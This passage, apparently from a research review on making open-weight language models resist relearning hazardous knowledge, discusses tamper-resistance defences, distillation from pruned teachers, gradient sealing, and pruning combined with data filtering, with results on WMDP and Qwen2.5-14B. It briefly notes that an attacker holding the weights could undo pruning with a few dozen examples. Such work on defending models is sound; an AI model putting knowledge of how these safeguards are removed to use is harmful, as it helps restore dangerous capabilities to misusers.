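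The defence appears to do little harm to ordinary use. The team adjusted every defended model to keep at least 95% of its original usefulness. Three defended models learned harmless material almost as well as undefended ones, so the method does not simply make a model hard to train. On WMDP, the defence took only 80 training steps, plus the fine-tuning of the disposable copy.

### Combining these methods with pruning

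Distillation is the easiest of these methods to combine with saliency-based pruning. A developer could prune a model and use it as the teacher, so that the student never receives the knowledge left in the surviving weights. Lee and colleagues made their teachers only by fine-tuning, so the combination remains untested. The student would still learn anything the pruned teacher can display, probably including much of the cybersecurity knowledge that Qwen2.5-14B still showed after Forget-Retain Pruning.

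After pruning a model, a developer could improve the choice of weights to delete by retraining a copy on some of the hazardous text, seeing which neurons take over, and deleting those from the pruned model as well. An experiment on gradient sealing gives this idea some support. Neurons that changed most when a model learned one set of facts also tended to change most when it learned another set about the same authors, with a rank correlation of 0.62. But blocking all updates to the top 10% of neurons in each layer reduced learning by only 24%. Other neurons evidently accounted for most of the learning, so a developer might have to delete far more of them, which would increasingly damage the model's general ability.

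Pruning could also complement data filtering, since filtering removes knowledge and pruning has worked best on harmful behaviour. Deleting the weights that support harmful replies might stop a filtered model from helping with dangerous text in its prompt, as circuit breaking did. But an attacker who has the weights could probably undo the pruning with a few dozen examples and then put the dangerous text in the prompt.
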